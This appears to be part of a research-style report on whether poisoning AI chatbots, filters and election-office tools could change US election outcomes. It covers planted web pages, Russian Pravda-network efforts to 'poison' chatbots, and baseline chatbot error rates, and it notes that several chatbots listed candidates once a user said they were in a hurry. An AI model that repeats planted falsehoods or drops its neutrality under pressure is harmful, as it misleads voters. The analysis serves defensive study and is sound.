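| Offices' writing assistants | Yes, as with other chatbots | The employee who asked | An official post gives the wrong date |

### What election offices use

In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), conducted early that year, 16% of 834 local US election officials said they used AI in their work, up from 5% in 2024. They mostly used it to draft social media posts and press releases and to make graphics, according to the Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). A poisoned chatbot could put a false deadline in a draft, but it would reach the public only if an employee overlooked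 it. The mistake could then spread further than most, because chatbots often cite official websites.

According to the Brennan Center, some election offices have for years used older kinds of machine learning to filter spam, manage lists and make a first comparison of signatures on postal ballots. Officials may not have thought of these tools when they answered a survey about AI, so the 16% figure could be too low.

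Signature checking affects votes most directly. According to the Movement Advancement Project's *Mail Ballot Verification*, 39 states and the District of Columbia match signatures or other identifying information on postal ballots. VentureBeat's *Automatic signature verification software threatens to disenfranchise U.S. voters* cites a Reuters count of at least 29 counties in eight states that use software to check signatures, out of more than 3,000 counties nationwide. That count dates from 2020, so the number may have grown.

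Most of those counties bought their software from Parascript, a company in Colorado. According to Parascript's *SignatureXpert.AI*, the program compares the signature on a ballot with one or more signatures in the voter's record. An outsider can't easily poison it by publishing web pages and would more plausibly need access to the company's training data. Replacing a signature in the voter's record would also cause a mismatch, but that isn't data poisoning, and it would mislead a human reviewer just as easily. A Parascript executive told EE Times China that the software assists staff and does not handle ballots without manual intervention. The company has an interest in saying so, and staff in some counties may review the results more closely than in others.

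Voters can sometimes correct a wrong rejection. In Arizona in 2026, they had five calendar days after the election to confirm a signature that staff had questioned.

Software for maintaining voter lists looks for people who have moved, died or registered twice. Some of it may not learn from data. *Algorithmic Elections*, a law review article, cites a 2006 book that already described name-matching algorithms for this purpose, and a program that compares names and birth dates by fixed rules has no training data to poison. It can still make serious mistakes without being attacked. Brookings' *8 best practices for state election officials on AI* cites a study of list maintenance in Wisconsin in which Black voters were more than twice as likely as white voters to be wrongly flagged as ineligible.

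An election office's spam filter may be the easiest of these tools to poison, as the attempts on Gmail's filter suggest. An attacker who trained it to block legitimate mail might divert a state agency's warning or a voter's request for help to a folder that nobody reads. This would be a nuisance and occasionally worse, but the office could still receive calls and letters.

Nobody appears to have publicly reported the poisoning of any of these election-office tools, and none of them counts votes. Before the 2024 election, security experts interviewed for the Brennan Center's *Artificial intelligence and election security* thought offices could effectively counter AI-related security risks with established safeguards, including paper backups. The federal government has since cut its election security support, and 75% of the officials surveyed in 2026 said their state or local government had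 provided nothing extra to make up for it.

### Platforms' content filters

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes language models as now a primary tool for moderating posts and checking facts on social media. If a platform trains its filter on users' reports, a coordinated group could report accurate posts about voting as false until the filter began to remove similar ones. The platform could restore those posts later, but restoring a post about voter registration after the deadline would be of little use.

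There is much less public evidence about these filters than about chatbots. An outside researcher can ask a chatbot many questions, but usually can't see what a filter learned from or which posts it removed. Groups of users can also get a post taken down by filing false reports, without changing the filter, so many wrongful removals wouldn't by themselves show that anyone had poisoned the training data.

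### How many voters ask a chatbot

A planted page can affect a vote through a chatbot only if someone asks the chatbot about the page's subject. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

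These figures include people who only planned to use AI, so the share who used it may be smaller. A Rainey Center survey quoted in CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* found that only 9% planned to research the midterms with a language model. In Britain, 4.5% said they had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote. But 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, and some of them may not consider that using AI.

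Several voters said in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. One voter in West Virginia spent hours discussing the ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, the chatbot replied that it had found less detailed material from one Senate candidate and had avoided assuming that the candidate held the party's usual views. That was the right response to missing information, but a planted page about the candidate's supposed views might have filled the gap.

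### Whether a planted page would reach the answer

A planted page about how to vote has to compete with government and non-profit sources. In June 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues asked six leading models questions about ten states, with web search switched on. In answers to ordinary voting questions, 60% of citations were to government sources and about 25% to civic non-profits. The researchers saw no evidence of successful training-data manipulation in this mix, though the result is reassuring only about retrieval.

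Some companies have also arranged to use sources that outsiders can't easily change. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, in the newsletter anchorchange, reports that in autumn 2026 ChatGPT was due to take voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press.

Official sources offer less protection when a rule has just changed, because old pages stay online. Five of the six models tested by de la Fuente and colleagues gave an outdated deadline for fixing a questioned signature in Arizona, five business days instead of five calendar days. A voter who followed that advice after the 3 November election could have missed the deadline by two days. The researchers suspect that up-to-date information was hard for the models to find, which is also when a planted page would be most effective.

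Answers about candidates are more exposed to poisoning than answers about procedure. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search early that year. Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of all links and was their most-used source for questions about candidates. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so a chatbot that reads the live page could repeat a false edit before another editor removes it.

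A separate study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) found that chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sites when asked about opponents' accusations against a candidate. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports this finding and adds that campaigns and influence operations already write pages for chatbots to repeat. Much of that material may be accurate, or at least sincerely partisan, and search-engine marketing has worked similarly for years, so not every page written for a chatbot should count as poison.

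### How often chatbots are wrong without an attack

The IFPG study tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions voters ask. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Nothing in NPR's account suggests that anyone planted these errors.

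Chatbots therefore mislead some voters even without an attack, and an attack matters only to the extent that it adds errors or changes whom they affect. As with a backdoor's success rate, the attack's effect is the error rate with the attack, *e*, minus the rate without it, *b*. This effect is hard to measure because nobody has a stable value for *b*.

| Test | Date | What the researchers tested | Wrong or outdated |
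|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT; Google AI | 8.2%; 6.9% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT; Google AI | 0% |
| ISD, English | June 2026 | Six models | 12% |
| ISD, Spanish | June 2026 | Six models | 18% |
| IFPG | October 2026 | Seven chatbots and search tools | 13.9% |

The difference between the February and October results does not establish that an attack began in between, because the studies used different questions, states, chatbots and standards. The 0% should also be interpreted cautiously, because Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links partway through the second round. All 79 answers collected through one test account were such lists, which contain no advice that could be wrong.

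The baseline error rate also depends on the chatbot. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used a developer interface. IFPG said it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so its error rate could fall even during an attack.

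Small effects are hard to detect against this background. To have an 80% chance of noticing a change at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly this many independent answers with the attack and as many without it:

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[b(1-b)+e(1-e)\big]}{(e-b)^2}$$

*n* is about 240 for a rise from 14% to 24% and about 5,000 for a rise from 14% to 16%. ISD had a total of 900 answers to ordinary questions in English across all six models and ten states.

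A better method would be to ask the same chatbot the same questions on the same day, both with the suspect pages available and with them blocked. The errors can also help identify their source. Many that ISD found were outdated laws, such as Minnesota's former rule about who could witness an absentee ballot. If a chatbot instead gave a date that had never been correct and appeared only on a newly created website, even a few such answers would be strong evidence that the website was the source, but they wouldn't show who created it or why.

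Knowing the ordinary error rate also helps guard against false accusations. After a close result, the losing side could find real examples of chatbots giving its supporters the wrong deadline and call them sabotage. With an ordinary error rate of 14%, such examples would be easy to find in any election, even without sabotage.

### Whether voters would believe it

In a poll for AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), only 9% of US adults said they would be very likely to consider something factual because an AI had verified it. But someone who distrusts AI in general may still accept a plausible date from a chatbot, particularly if checking it seems unnecessary.

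Experiments show that people learn from chatbots. In three experiments led by Semra Sevi at the University of Toronto, nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 could discuss their priorities with a voting-advice chatbot, and the researchers found large effects on knowledge (Macdonald 2026). This helps voters if the chatbot's information is accurate, but they might well absorb false information the same way.

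Chatbots can also change political attitudes when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed an issue with a model instructed to persuade them of one side. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points more persuasive than a static message it had written, a difference of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. By those figures, the conversations moved attitudes by about ten points in all. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

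Earlier comparisons found AI more persuasive than online crowd workers, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that it was also more persuasive than human experts. Campaigns already send billions of text messages in each US election cycle, so text-based dialogue is a realistic setting.

These experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot can persuade people, but weak evidence that poisoning would make it do so, because the researchers told the models to persuade. The same is true of another comparison, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covered immigration and the minimum wage. A company that runs a chatbot can give it that instruction, but someone who plants a web page can usually only supply a false claim, which the chatbot may report neutrally, attribute to a doubtful source or refute. When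 ISD put false or misleading election claims to the six models in English, they refuted 91% and affirmed about 1%. Most of those claims were already well known, but ISD's researchers warn that a new or very local rumour might fare better.

Poisoned training data could in principle give a chatbot a lasting preference for a candidate, but fine-tuning removed most of the bias that Graf and colleagues planted.

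### From a wrong answer to a lost vote

A false deadline is a simpler way to affect an election than a false story about a candidate, because it doesn't have to persuade anybody to change sides. The voter only has to believe it and not learn the correct date in time, though they may hear it from an election office, a campaign or a neighbour.

A wrong answer about a candidate could affect whom someone votes for. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined at first, but when the supposed voter followed up and claimed to be in a hurry, all except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated preferences. If a planted page had misrepresented a candidate's position on abortion, the list could have included the wrong person, and the voter might never have seen the false claim.

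No published study has followed a planted page all the way to a changed vote. A worked example shows how quickly the numbers shrink. Take a county with 100,000 adults, of whom 12% ask a chatbot one question about how to vote, as in the AP-NORC poll if everyone who planned to ask did so. The remaining figures are invented. Suppose a planted page makes an extra 5% of the answers wrong, half the people who get those answers believe them, and a fifth of the believers fail to vote as a result:

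$$100{,}000\times0.12\times0.05\times0.5\times0.2=60$$

The attack results in 60 lost votes. If 36 of them would have gone to one candidate and 24 to the other, the margin changes by 12. That could decide a council seat but rarely anything larger. Even without an attack, about 700 of the 12,000 people who asked would have received a potentially misleading answer, at the rate IFPG measured.

To do more damage, an attacker would have to mislead mainly one side's voters. The attacker could try to select them by language. In ISD's test, 18% of Spanish answers were wrong or outdated, compared with 12% of English ones, and Spanish answers were more often incomplete. However, Spanish speakers don't all vote alike. These errors also put them at a disadvantage even without an attack.

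### Reports from Australia and Japan

In May 2025 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that Russian propagandists were using a site called Pravda Australia to try to "poison" chatbots before that year's federal election. Also in 2025, the Global Influence Operations Report, which tracks foreign propaganda, described similar Russian manipulation of AI around Japan's election. A commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) summarises both reports sceptically.

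The Australian report makes an attempt plausible, because the site belonged to the Pravda network, whose pages chatbots had already cited elsewhere. But the network publishes for dozens of countries all the time, so the site wasn't necessarily aimed at the election. The case reaches the grade "planted in real data". A higher grade would require evidence that the site caused chatbots to give Australians false answers about the election. There is even less evidence for the Japanese case, as UTS relays it.

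The ABC also quoted John Dougan, the American propagandist in Moscow, who boasted that his websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". His figure is unreliable as a measurement because he benefits from seeming influential. It is close to the share of chatbot answers that NewsGuard found repeating Russian claims, but that is very different from a share of the world's AI systems.

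Alena Radina, who wrote the commentary, tried some of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot in November 2025. Both rejected the false claims and cited no Pravda site. Radina calls the test anecdotal, and it is weak evidence about either election because the questions concerned Ukraine and the Australian vote had taken place six months earlier. Answers saved during the campaign would be much better evidence, especially answers to questions about individual Australian constituencies, where a few planted pages would have competed with fewer accurate reports.
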